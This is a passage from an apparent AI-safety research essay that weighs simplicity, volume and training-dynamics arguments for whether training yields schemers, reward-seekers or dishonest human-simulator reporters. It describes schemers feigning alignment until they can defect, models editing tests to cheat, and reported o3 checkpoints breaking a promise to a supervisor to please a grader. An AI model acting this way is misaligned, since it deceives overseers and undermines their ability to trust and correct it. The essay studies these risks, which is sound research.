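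The common functions were also simple, as this bound predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the list of answers contains many repeated patterns. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound falls by a factor of 2^a for each extra bit of complexity, and b moves the whole bound up or down. So a resembles β, the number required to convert a gap in bits into odds in a simplicity argument for scheming.

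The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but a simple function can still be rare, so two candidates with the same K could occupy very different volumes. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory behind the bound predicts what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a network is biased. The evidence that networks are biased comes from sampling.

K here is the complexity of a network's answers, whereas the arguments about schemers and simulators concerned the complexity of the program that produces them. A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers about undetectable tampering, so P(f) can in principle compare them. An aligned model and a schemer differ as functions only on inputs where the schemer would defect, so if we leave those inputs out, the map sends both to the same function.

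### A bias that cancels the count

A random network is more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, but there are far fewer simple functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that in ordinary networks the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

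To test whether this bias matters for learning, they used ten-layer networks with seven inputs and a type of neuron whose simplicity bias weakens as the random starting weights get larger. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with small starting weights generalized much better than networks with large ones. Yet even with large weights, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. A learner with no bias, choosing at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance. Larger starting weights also hurt generalization on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

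Even an enormous bias towards simple functions can be too weak to favour them overall, because there are so many more complex functions. Suppose a function f of complexity K has probability P(f) proportional to 2^(−αK), and the number of functions at complexity K is proportional to 2^K. Their combined probability is then proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. With α = 0.9, adding 100 bits of complexity multiplies the total by 2^10 = 1,024.

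The same calculation shows when Hubinger's shortcut of comparing only the simplest schemer with the simplest aligned model would fail. With α = 1, a class of 2^20 functions that are each 20 bits more complex than the simplest has the same combined probability as the simplest function alone. With α = 0.9, the class has four times as much.

However, a large number of goals doesn't necessarily mean a large number of functions. A schemer whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is gold coins give the same outputs while both pretend to be aligned. They count as different functions only if they behave differently after they defect, and we can't learn from the seven-input networks how much that behaviour varies.

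### Does gradient descent follow the volumes?

Random sampling matters for training only if gradient descent tends to find the functions that occupy the most volume. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this on the task of telling even digits from odd ones. They trained networks from a million random starts on 10,000 images and recorded how each network labelled 100 new ones, out of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labellings. They also estimated how often each labelling would come up if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training images.

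For the most common labellings, the two frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. The two methods also gave similar results on pictures of clothes, film reviews and a small set of radar data. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cites this line of work as evidence for low path dependence, because the route that training takes can't matter much if the outcome is close to a random draw.

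Drawing random weights until a network classifies 10,000 images correctly is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. Researchers who studied finite networks directly got conflicting results, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) set out to reconcile them in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and these networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and methods from molecular physics, and found that in many cases typical solutions generalized as well as trained networks or better.

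Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm moves randomly through the settings but becomes less likely to enter a combination the more often it has been there, so it reaches even very rare combinations. How much it has to lower the chance of entering each combination shows how common that combination is. With 30, 300 and 600 training images, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

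If that trend continued, volume would be a good guide to models trained on trillions of words. But that is a long way to extrapolate from 600 images, and there are reasons to expect the optimizer to matter too. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds. Scherlis and Belrose (*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025) note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, may partly cancel the advantage of functions with large volumes.

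The agreement on digits also isn't evidence of which reporter to expect. The 100 test images came from the same source as the training images, and an experiment of this kind would count the translator and simulator as one function unless its test set included tampering that no person could detect. A tenfold discrepancy is about 3.3 bits, which could reverse the result if the candidates' volumes were nearly equal but would hardly matter if they differed by 50 bits.

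### The smallest network that explains the data

Why should a random network that fits the data generalize at all? Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result that involves no gradient descent. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the correct function. We then draw a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of new examples that it gets wrong is very likely to be at most about

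w × d × W × D / n

If a network is 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, and a function needs only 10 neurons in each of 3 layers, the product in the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about nine million weights. The number of examples needed depends partly on the smallest network that explains the data, even though the random draw doesn't depend on size.

This happens because a small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways. The spare neurons can have almost any weights as long as they don't affect the output. The small network's own weights can also vary slightly without much changing the function it computes. Together, these versions fill far more of weight space than networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

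Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some corrupted labels. If there are few enough of them, the random network can reproduce them exactly and still be right about almost everything else. This is encouraging for honest reporting if the labellers' mistakes are few and arbitrary. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, a small network might be able to reproduce them, as a human simulator would.

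The theorem also covers only new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where a translator and a simulator agree. The proof suggests that a candidate gets more volume if a smaller network can compute it. But it gives only a lower bound on each candidate's volume, and comparing lower bounds doesn't show which volume is larger.

### Networks trained to fail

Solutions that generalize badly do exist, and they are easy to find for someone who looks for them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced the "poisoned" networks that Belrose and Pope cite against counting arguments. They trained networks to label some examples correctly and a separate set incorrectly:

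loss = (1 − β) × error on the training set + β × penalty for correct answers on the poison set

Here β is the fraction of each training batch that comes from the poison set. The ordinary network scored 98.5 per cent on a toy task with two interleaved spirals. The poisoned networks scored less than 53 per cent on the same task, where guessing would score 50. Huang and colleagues found a poisoned network close to every point they checked along the path of ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 97.1 per cent and a poisoned one 28.2 per cent, although both got every training image right.

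They then measured how far they could move the weights in each of 3,000 random directions before the loss rose above a cutoff, and used these distances to estimate the volume around each solution. For house numbers, the volume around good solutions was at least 10^10,000 times as large as the volume around bad ones. Small differences in many directions can produce such ratios. If one region is 1 per cent narrower than another in each of a million directions, its volume is smaller by a factor of about 10^4,365.

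Schemers don't necessarily have tiny volumes like poisoned networks, even though both do well in training and badly elsewhere. A poisoned network has to distinguish the training points from very similar points that it gets wrong, so the boundary between its answers twists around individual examples, and a small change to the weights moves the boundary across some of them. A schemer doesn't need to remember which examples were in training, because it can apply one rule about when to defect. A human simulator also follows a regular rule. The experiment is therefore evidence against models that fail in arbitrary ways, but much weaker evidence against models whose failures follow from a compact rule.

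A simple rule can occupy a small volume of parameter space. Huang and colleagues gave networks a task in which a circle separated red points from blue ones. The networks found the circle when the gap between the colours was wide, but drew irregular boundaries around individual red points when it was very narrow. A circle was still a short description of the answer, but it passed so close to the points that slight changes to the weights would have misclassified them. Even a translator with a short description could have the same disadvantage if its answers depended on small differences in the predictor's state.

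In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that even among sensible networks, the one that generalises better can have the smaller volume. They trained digit classifiers on different numbers of images. Networks trained on 60,000 images scored about 98 per cent on new ones, and networks trained on 60 scored about 68 per cent. But when they measured volume using only the loss on the 60 images, which all the networks fit, the worse networks had much more of it. Adding data made the better networks' volume relatively large, mainly because the worse networks' volume shrank faster.

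More data reduces the worse digit classifier's volume because that classifier gets new examples wrong. When training a reporter, more ordinary data doesn't reduce the simulator's volume, because the simulator gets every ordinary question right.

Fan and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern that training finds the largest volume. One was in modular arithmetic (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock). A network first memorized its training examples and later learned to solve new ones, and the volume around it fell throughout. Earlier work had found that such networks end up with a simple algorithm. So neither a simple algorithm nor good performance guarantees a large volume.

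### How volume measures complexity

Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume of the region around a trained network as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall within it. They move away from the trained weights in a straight line until the network's output probabilities differ too much from the original's, and repeat this in many directions. Most random directions miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so a simple average can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce this error, they sample the flatter directions more often, using information the optimizer already records.

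For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. Carlsmith's limit of 50 bits on the difference between an aligned model and a schemer would be one part in 24 million of that total. The estimate has errors of millions of orders of magnitude, so it couldn't detect a 50-bit difference even if the limit were right and those bits affected the odds.

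The method can detect larger differences. Scherlis and Belrose poisoned a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier and found less volume around it than around a normal one. The difference appeared even when they measured the volume on training images that both networks classified well. They hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming or backdoors. This would work if the hidden behaviour took up enough extra information in the weights, but according to the simplicity argument for schemers, it does not.

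Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, gives volume a more precise connection to complexity. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of a solution's. As c gets smaller,

V(c) is roughly proportional to c^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient, the measure of complexity that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for language models. Consider a model with only two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the weights with a loss below c form a disc with area πc, so λ = 1. If y makes no difference and the loss is just x², they form a strip of width 2√c, so λ = ½. Reducing c by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The second solution keeps more of its volume because it has only one weight that needs to be accurate.

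More training examples have a similar effect to a smaller c, because they rule out weights that are only slightly wrong. If learning follows Bayes' rule, the odds between a good solution G and a bad one B with the same loss therefore change with the number of examples n, roughly as

n^(λ_B − λ_G)

If λ is 2.5 lower for G than for B, a million examples favour G by a factor of 10^15, or about 50 bits, even if both solutions get every example right. In a network, each reporter is a region of weight space that includes slightly inaccurate versions, and more examples may eliminate those versions faster in one region than in the other. Training may therefore change the odds between two reporters even on questions they answer equally well, which it could not do if each reporter were a single fixed model.

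So ordinary data could favour the translator or the simulator, whichever has the lower λ, even if it includes no question on which they disagree. The same is true of aligned models and schemers. The formula ignores constants and assumes a large n and Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only approximates. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia changed with their cutoff as if every parameter mattered, so they did not see the redundancy that usually makes λ small. They suspect that their definition of volume caused this.

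### Shallow networks and sudden changes

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope give two reasons for thinking that real networks are biased against scheming. One is that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones. In many architectures, each layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, so the network's output combines routes through many layers with routes through only a few. Scheming seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a short route.

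How much a bias towards shallow computation counts against scheming depends on how many steps scheming takes. In Carlsmith's example, deciding to play along took ten steps in a network that could perform 10,000. A model that is useful for difficult work has to chain many steps together whether or not it schemes, and it can spread them over many passes if it writes out its reasoning. So the bias is evidence against scheming in weak models, but it becomes less informative as models learn to plan.

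A bias towards shallow computation could favour either reporter, as a speed prior could. The simulator may need only a few steps, and the translator can be as shallow only if the predictor has already computed the diamond's location.

The other reason is that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. According to Belrose and Pope, a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming.

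But a sudden change in behaviour can still be rare. Suppose a schemer looks for seven yes-or-no signs and defects only if all seven are present. There are 128 combinations of signs, and flipping any one of the seven signs in each makes 896 possible changes. Only 14 of them alter what the schemer does. For a function that just copies one of its inputs, which is about as simple as a useful rule can be, 128 of the 896 changes alter the output. By this measure the schemer is very smooth, though never defecting is smoother still, because none of the changes alter the behaviour.

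A better version of the argument is that training contains no successful defections, so a network biased towards smooth functions should extend its good behaviour to real opportunities to defect that look like training. Whether they look alike depends on how the network represents them. One wrong character in a password is a small change to the text but a large change in what will happen, and a capable model has to treat it as a large change. If a model can tell real opportunities from staged ones, it may represent them very differently, and a smooth function of that representation can then give them different responses. The bias is therefore some evidence against schemers that have to pick up on subtle cues, but weaker evidence against those that understand their situation well.

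The argument doesn't work against human simulators, which never need to change their behaviour. As a thief's tampering improves, the simulator keeps answering as a viewer would, just as it did in training. As a function of the footage, the simulator is smoother than the translator. A real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same picture, so the simulator gives the same answer about both, while the translator gives different answers. As a function of the predictor's internal state, the translator may be smoother, because the simulator's answer can flip when a small change in the thief's timing hides the theft from the camera. A bias that helps against schemers could thus make dishonest reporters more likely, depending on whether the reporter's input is the footage or the predictor's internal state.

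### Measuring a toy translator and a toy simulator

None of these experiments compared a translator with a simulator, but the seven-input network is small enough for this comparison. Suppose four inputs are the predictor's internal state, which encodes whether the diamond is present. Another input indicates whether the footage shows a diamond, and the last two indicate signs of tampering that a viewer would notice. The translator decodes the internal state to determine whether the diamond is there. The simulator answers "yes" if the footage shows a diamond and neither sign of tampering is present.

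| Situation | Footage shows diamond | Visible sign | Number of inputs | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | Yes | No | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, no tampering | No | No | 8 | No | No |
| Diamond gone, clumsy tampering | Yes | Yes | 24 | No | No |
| Diamond gone, undetectable tampering | Yes | No | 8 | No | Yes |

These figures assume that half of the 16 possible states mean the diamond is present. The top three rows give 40 training questions, on which the two reporters agree. The researcher would draw random weights, keep every network that answered all 40 correctly, and record its answers to the eight questions in the last row. A network that answered "no" to all eight would count as a translator, and one that answered "yes" to all eight would count as a simulator. The other 254 answer patterns would be mixtures. The ratio of translators to simulators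 would estimate the prior odds without requiring a choice of programming language.

The researcher could then make translation harder without changing the simulator. In an easy version, the diamond is present whenever the first state input is 1, so the translator only has to copy that input. In a hard version, the diamond is present whenever an odd number of the four state inputs are 1. Under both rules the diamond is present in eight of the 16 states, so the table stays the same. If translators were more common than simulators in the easy version but less common in the hard one, the crossover that Christiano and colleagues predicted for description length would also exist for volume. Ten billion draws might not produce any translators in the hard version, but the algorithm Pakman and colleagues used could then estimate how rare they are.

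An eighth input could state what the viewer believes, as if the predictor also modelled people. In the easy version, each reporter would then only have to copy one input, and both would be equally likely to do so if the researcher draws the weights for every input from the same distribution. But the simulator could also get its answer from the footage and the signs of tampering, and these extra routes would probably give it more volume than the honest reporter. This disadvantage for honesty would not show up in a comparison of the shortest descriptions.

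Training the same networks by gradient descent from thousands of random starts would show whether the prior odds predict what training produces. A toy schemer is harder to build, because a seven-input network can defect when certain signs are present but has no goal that explains why, and random weights almost never produce a network that plans. A more useful experiment would start with a network that already plans and measure how much of the weight space around it leads to each kind of goal.

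## What training itself favours: experiments on tied generalizations

Simplicity, speed and volume are all criteria for comparing finished models. But training passes through thousands of unfinished models first, and two candidates that earn the same reward at the end may have earned very different rewards earlier in training. If whatever is useful early tends to persist, the order of learning could matter as much as the final model's description length.

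### Does the route matter?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence includes an experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new sentences of the same kind, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. A copy could do well by tracking who did what to whom, or often just by checking that the two sentences used the same words. To distinguish these rules, the researchers used pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share every word although neither follows from the other. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across the copies.

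Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that earn reward, can be even more erratic. Hubinger notes that the same setup may succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in another. In a recent toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained one small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it score its own answers from 0 to 9. Some runs ended with a model that claimed to have feelings, one with a model that spoke like a party loyalist, and another with a model that wrote hyphenated nonsense. Because the model scored itself, an early chance difference could change the scoring as well as the answers, so the runs probably diverged more than they would have with a fixed reward.

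Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network memorizes its arithmetic examples but eventually converges on an exact algorithm, regardless of what it did in between. He also cites the close match between the results of gradient descent and those of randomly sampling weights.

The BERT copies and the arithmetic networks both had two ways to fit their training data, but the arithmetic networks kept training for a very long time after they had fitted it, so even a weak bias in training toward one solution could have an effect. A short training run may therefore keep a solution reached by chance early on that a longer run would replace. The chance of getting a schemer or a human simulator would then depend most on the path training takes if training stops soon after the candidates fit the data equally well.

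### How a proxy could become a plan

Under high path dependence, Hubinger compares candidates by how many changes it takes to reach them and how much each change improves performance. His account starts with proxies, which are rough stand-ins for what training rewards. For example, in a game where the coin is always on the right, moving right is a good proxy for getting the coin.

The model also learns about the world, including how its own training works. Better proxies and better knowledge both bring diminishing returns, so Hubinger expects gradient descent to improve them together. At some point the model has more information about what its developers want than its proxies capture. Hubinger calls this difference an overhang. The extra information would earn the model more reward, but it doesn't yet control the model's behaviour.

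The overhang never appears if the proxies become perfect before the model learns about its training. The model is then internally aligned, and gradient descent puts no pressure on it to change. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for a complicated objective, because most of the early gains come from understanding the world. It is more plausible for a simple objective such as predicting text.

Gradient descent could also replace the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want, which gives a corrigibly aligned model. The pointer is hard to aim, though. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people will follow them instead, even if it later learns which duck is its mother. Training would have to correct many such errors in the pointer one at a time.

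On the third route, the model keeps its proxies and extends them into the future. A model that wanted coins in the current episode now wants coins forever. If it understands training and can plan, it will work out that it should do whatever training rewards until it is free to collect coins. Its performance immediately becomes as good as its knowledge allows, without further refinement of the pointer. After that, the reward is the same whether the model wants coins or stamps, so gradient descent puts almost no pressure on the goal to change. Hubinger considers this the shortest of the three routes.

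The weak point is whether training would reward a *gradual* extension of the goal. Take the earlier robot, whose goal is to be at B and whose developers can change it only after each of the first two rounds. If it goes to B immediately, it gets one visit. If it plays along twice, it gets no visits in those rounds and one in every later round. A robot whose goal covers the next *h* rounds therefore gets *h* − 2 visits by waiting, if *h* is at least 2. The two plans tie at three rounds, and at four, waiting gets two visits instead of one. So extending the robot's horizon from one round to two doesn't change its behaviour or its reward, and gradient descent gets no signal to extend it further.

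A network might avoid this problem if several goals compete to control its actions. When a questioner asked whether a pointer could gradually replace the proxies, Hubinger described a new circuit that starts with a little influence and gains more because it performs better than the old ones. A long-term goal could take over in the same way, but only if a version with a long enough horizon already existed in the network, and this account doesn't explain where that version would come from.

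### The reporter's first useful circuit

Something similar could happen in the vault example. Suppose that nobody tampers with the camera in 90 per cent of the training cases. In the other 10 per cent, a thief takes the diamond and crudely fakes the footage in one of five equally common ways. The first useful circuit is probably one that answers "yes" whenever the predicted footage shows a diamond, since that answer is right 90 per cent of the time.

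Gradient descent could improve this circuit by adding a detector for each kind of visible tampering. Each detector would add two percentage points, so five would make the reporter perfect on the training data. That reporter would also be a rough human simulator, since it would judge the footage by signs a person would notice. Alternatively, gradient descent could connect the reporter to the predictor's record of where the diamond is, which would add all ten points at once.

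Whether training finds the translator or the detectors first depends on the predictor. If the predictor has a variable for the diamond's location, a small change to the reporter may be enough to produce the translator, which is the larger improvement. If the reporter has to work out the location from thousands of atoms, a half-built translator may be no better than guessing, whereas each detector helps as soon as it exists. The detectors also leave less for the translator to add, so once four are in place, a perfect translator would improve the score by only two points.

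This reverses one part of Hubinger's story, in which a model whose proxies become perfect early stays aligned because training has no errors left to correct. A reporter whose rules about footage become perfect early stays dishonest for the same reason. Training keeps the first solution that works well enough, and in the vault that solution is likely to be a dishonest reporter.

A reporter built from a language model may start even closer to the simulator, because it has already learned to predict what people write. Developers could try to change the order of learning, for example by starting with questions about times when the camera was off and getting the labels by opening the vault afterwards. A rule that relies on footage would be useless at first. With high path dependence, the reporter might keep whatever it learned in this phase, but with low path dependence the later training would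 decide the outcome.

### A coin that moved and a witness called Bob

In CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right, a program generates the levels. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, and their agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Moving the coin in about 2 per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem.

So the agents' preference for running right was strong enough to decide a tie, but too weak to persist against much contrary evidence. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels in which an agent could learn that the end of the level isn't the goal. Hubinger mentions that researchers who looked inside agents of this kind found a coin detector connected to their actions. A network can evidently contain the beginnings of a better rule while it still relies on a worse one, and a few examples may only need to make it rely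 more on the better one. This is encouraging for problems where developers can provide examples that distinguish the two rules, but they can't do that for undetectable tampering.

The closest experiment on reporters used "quirky" language models, which Mallen, Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained models on 12 sets of questions to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts can succeed by reading either the model's internal representation of the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give.

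On Bob's prompts, where the model's output differs from its latent knowledge, the probes mostly tracked the knowledge. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent when the new questions were also harder than the ones used to train the probe. The anomaly detectors that researchers later tried on quirky models were less consistent.

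The probe result is good evidence that a truthful answer can be easy to read from a network that is about to give a false one. But Alice is always right, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe that reports the truth from one that simulates Alice. The questions also concern things that the models already represent in a simple form, which makes this a favourable case for translation, because the predictor already has the human concept and the reporter only has to locate it.

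### Whose side does the model take?

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often an automated program, sets the reward for each attempt. A model could do what its developers intend, or it could work out what the grader will reward and do that. The two policies behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader while keeping the reward the same. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour. This definition is broader than the usual sense of "reward-seeker" because it also covers a schemer that pleases the grader only as a means to something else.

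To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe only what users and graders want, never how a model behaves, so the model can't simply copy behaviour from them. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because models sometimes recognise that as a test.

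Let R(G = f, D = not f) be how often the model uses style f when it believes that the grader G wants f and another authority D, such as users or developers, doesn't. The measure is then

gap = R(G = f, D = not f) − R(G = not f, D = f)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the opposing authority. The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that everyone else agrees. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given text saying that European law required a certain style, and it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

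The method mostly worked on models whose loyalties Højmark and colleagues had chosen. For instance, a model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points when the documents set the grader against users. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and European law. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

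The largest effect concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but finishing the task meant breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
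|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a task with an incentive to falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints might learn the documents better or reason for longer, but found none of them adequate.

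A further experiment used models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the training taught something broader than that one form of cheating.

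Cheating differs from reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could hard-code the answers to a test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. That model seeks reward, yet it behaves as intended. Conversely, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a grader.

The trend across checkpoints comes from one training run and may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented beliefs may not have influenced its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that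 a null result on a new model could have either cause. For now, we can reasonably conclude that RL *can* make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that it usually does.

### Why a general habit gains on a local one

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) suggests why RL could have this effect even if the intended behaviour earns the same reward. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. The patterns that do best include reward-seeking, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow motives that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

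The intended motive does as well as these only if the reward is accurate. When disobeying an instruction earns more reward than following it, training selects against obedience. Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that obedience will disappear, since real training is never long or thorough enough to leave only the best-scoring patterns. Current models, for example, may never have tried some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward.

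*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. If each behaviour's share grows in proportion to its reward, and nothing else changes the trait, the simplest form is

change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 40 per cent of its attempts. It succeeds in 60 per cent of those and in 50 per cent of the rest, so its average reward is 0.54. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.24 − 0.40 × 0.54 = 0.024. The share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader therefore rises by 0.024 / 0.54, or about 4.4 percentage points, even though the reward function does not directly reward it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits of this kind became more common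 when they correlated positively with reward and less common when they correlated negatively.

If the model succeeds equally often with and without the habit, the covariance in the equation is zero and the habit's share stops changing. Reward alone then can't explain why one candidate is more common than the other. The difference must come from the model's starting point, a bias such as one towards simplicity, or a period when one candidate succeeded more often.

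*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, examines that earlier period. In its model, every attempt either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill for the task. Both methods can eventually reach perfect performance, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. With a single training environment, reward-seeking can win by starting out more successful or by improving quickly enough to catch up. The more successful method then gets more practice, which improves it further. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics, focusing on how the model's state before RL affects them.

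Adding environments favours general habits over local skills, because practising a general habit in one environment can help in others. Suppose training allows a million attempts and a local skill takes 5,000 attempts to perfect. With ten environments, the model gets 100,000 attempts in each, enough to perfect a separate skill for each one. With a thousand environments, it gets only 1,000 attempts in each, too few to perfect any local skill, but a habit that helps everywhere still gets practice from all million attempts.

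The toy model therefore predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. It also predicts that the number of environments required rises as the trained model's starting probability of reasoning about reward falls, and that this relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. For example, if a tenfold drop in the starting probability required three times as many environments, a hundredfold drop would require about nine times as many.

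*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and the paper checks it on several training setups and models. The argument from diversity still needs such a test. The o3 results fit the toy model's prediction but don't test it, because all four checkpoints come from the same run and nobody varied the number of environments.

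Commenters on *Physics of RL* found gaps in the toy model. One wanted it to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward helps only when the model being trained already has the local skill, it might be more effective to train that skill directly. The commenter also noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking applies in every training environment, but so does "work out what the developers want and do it". Diverse environments therefore give us a reason to expect a general strategy rather than many local ones, but not a reason to expect one general strategy over another. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, and perhaps where it is easier to infer what a test checks than what a person meant. When the reward is accurate and the instructions are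 clear, the argument from diversity barely favours either the aligned model or the reward-seeker.

### When the labeller is the grader

A reporter's grader compares its answers with human labels, so working out what the grader will accept means working out what a person would say. This is the rule the human simulator follows. A reporter can follow it without having reward as a goal, because it only needs a circuit that predicts human answers. Training will strengthen that circuit whenever it helps match the labels.

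Varied training questions could help a simulator in the same way that they help reward-seeking. If developers train the reporter on questions about diamonds, doors, guards and many other subjects, a translator that needs a separate connection for each concept gets little training on each one. A simulator uses the same model of a person for every question, so all the training improves it. Developers who broaden the questions hoping to get a more general honest reporter might therefore get a more general simulator.

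The translator can match this advantage if it also has a general method, such as using the predictor's understanding of language to connect each word to the thing it refers to. This depends on whether the network has learned translation as one skill or as thousands. In a language model, predicting what people say is one well-practised skill from the start, but stating what the network itself has computed may not be.

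Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would take a language model that serves as both predictor and reporter, and train two copies on different sets of invented documents about a flicker in the vault's footage. In one set, engineers have established that the flicker means tampering, but labellers always ignore it. In the other, engineers have established that it is harmless, but labellers always treat it as tampering. The researchers would then ask each copy whether the diamond is safe when the footage flickers. A translator should follow the engineers, and a simulator should follow the labellers.

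The developers invent the facts, so they wouldn't need correct labels for tampering that people can't detect. Ordinary training data fails because nobody can supply those labels. The result would still apply only to kinds of tampering that people can describe in documents. A reporter might translate those honestly but simulate people on everything stranger.

### Reward-seeker or schemer?

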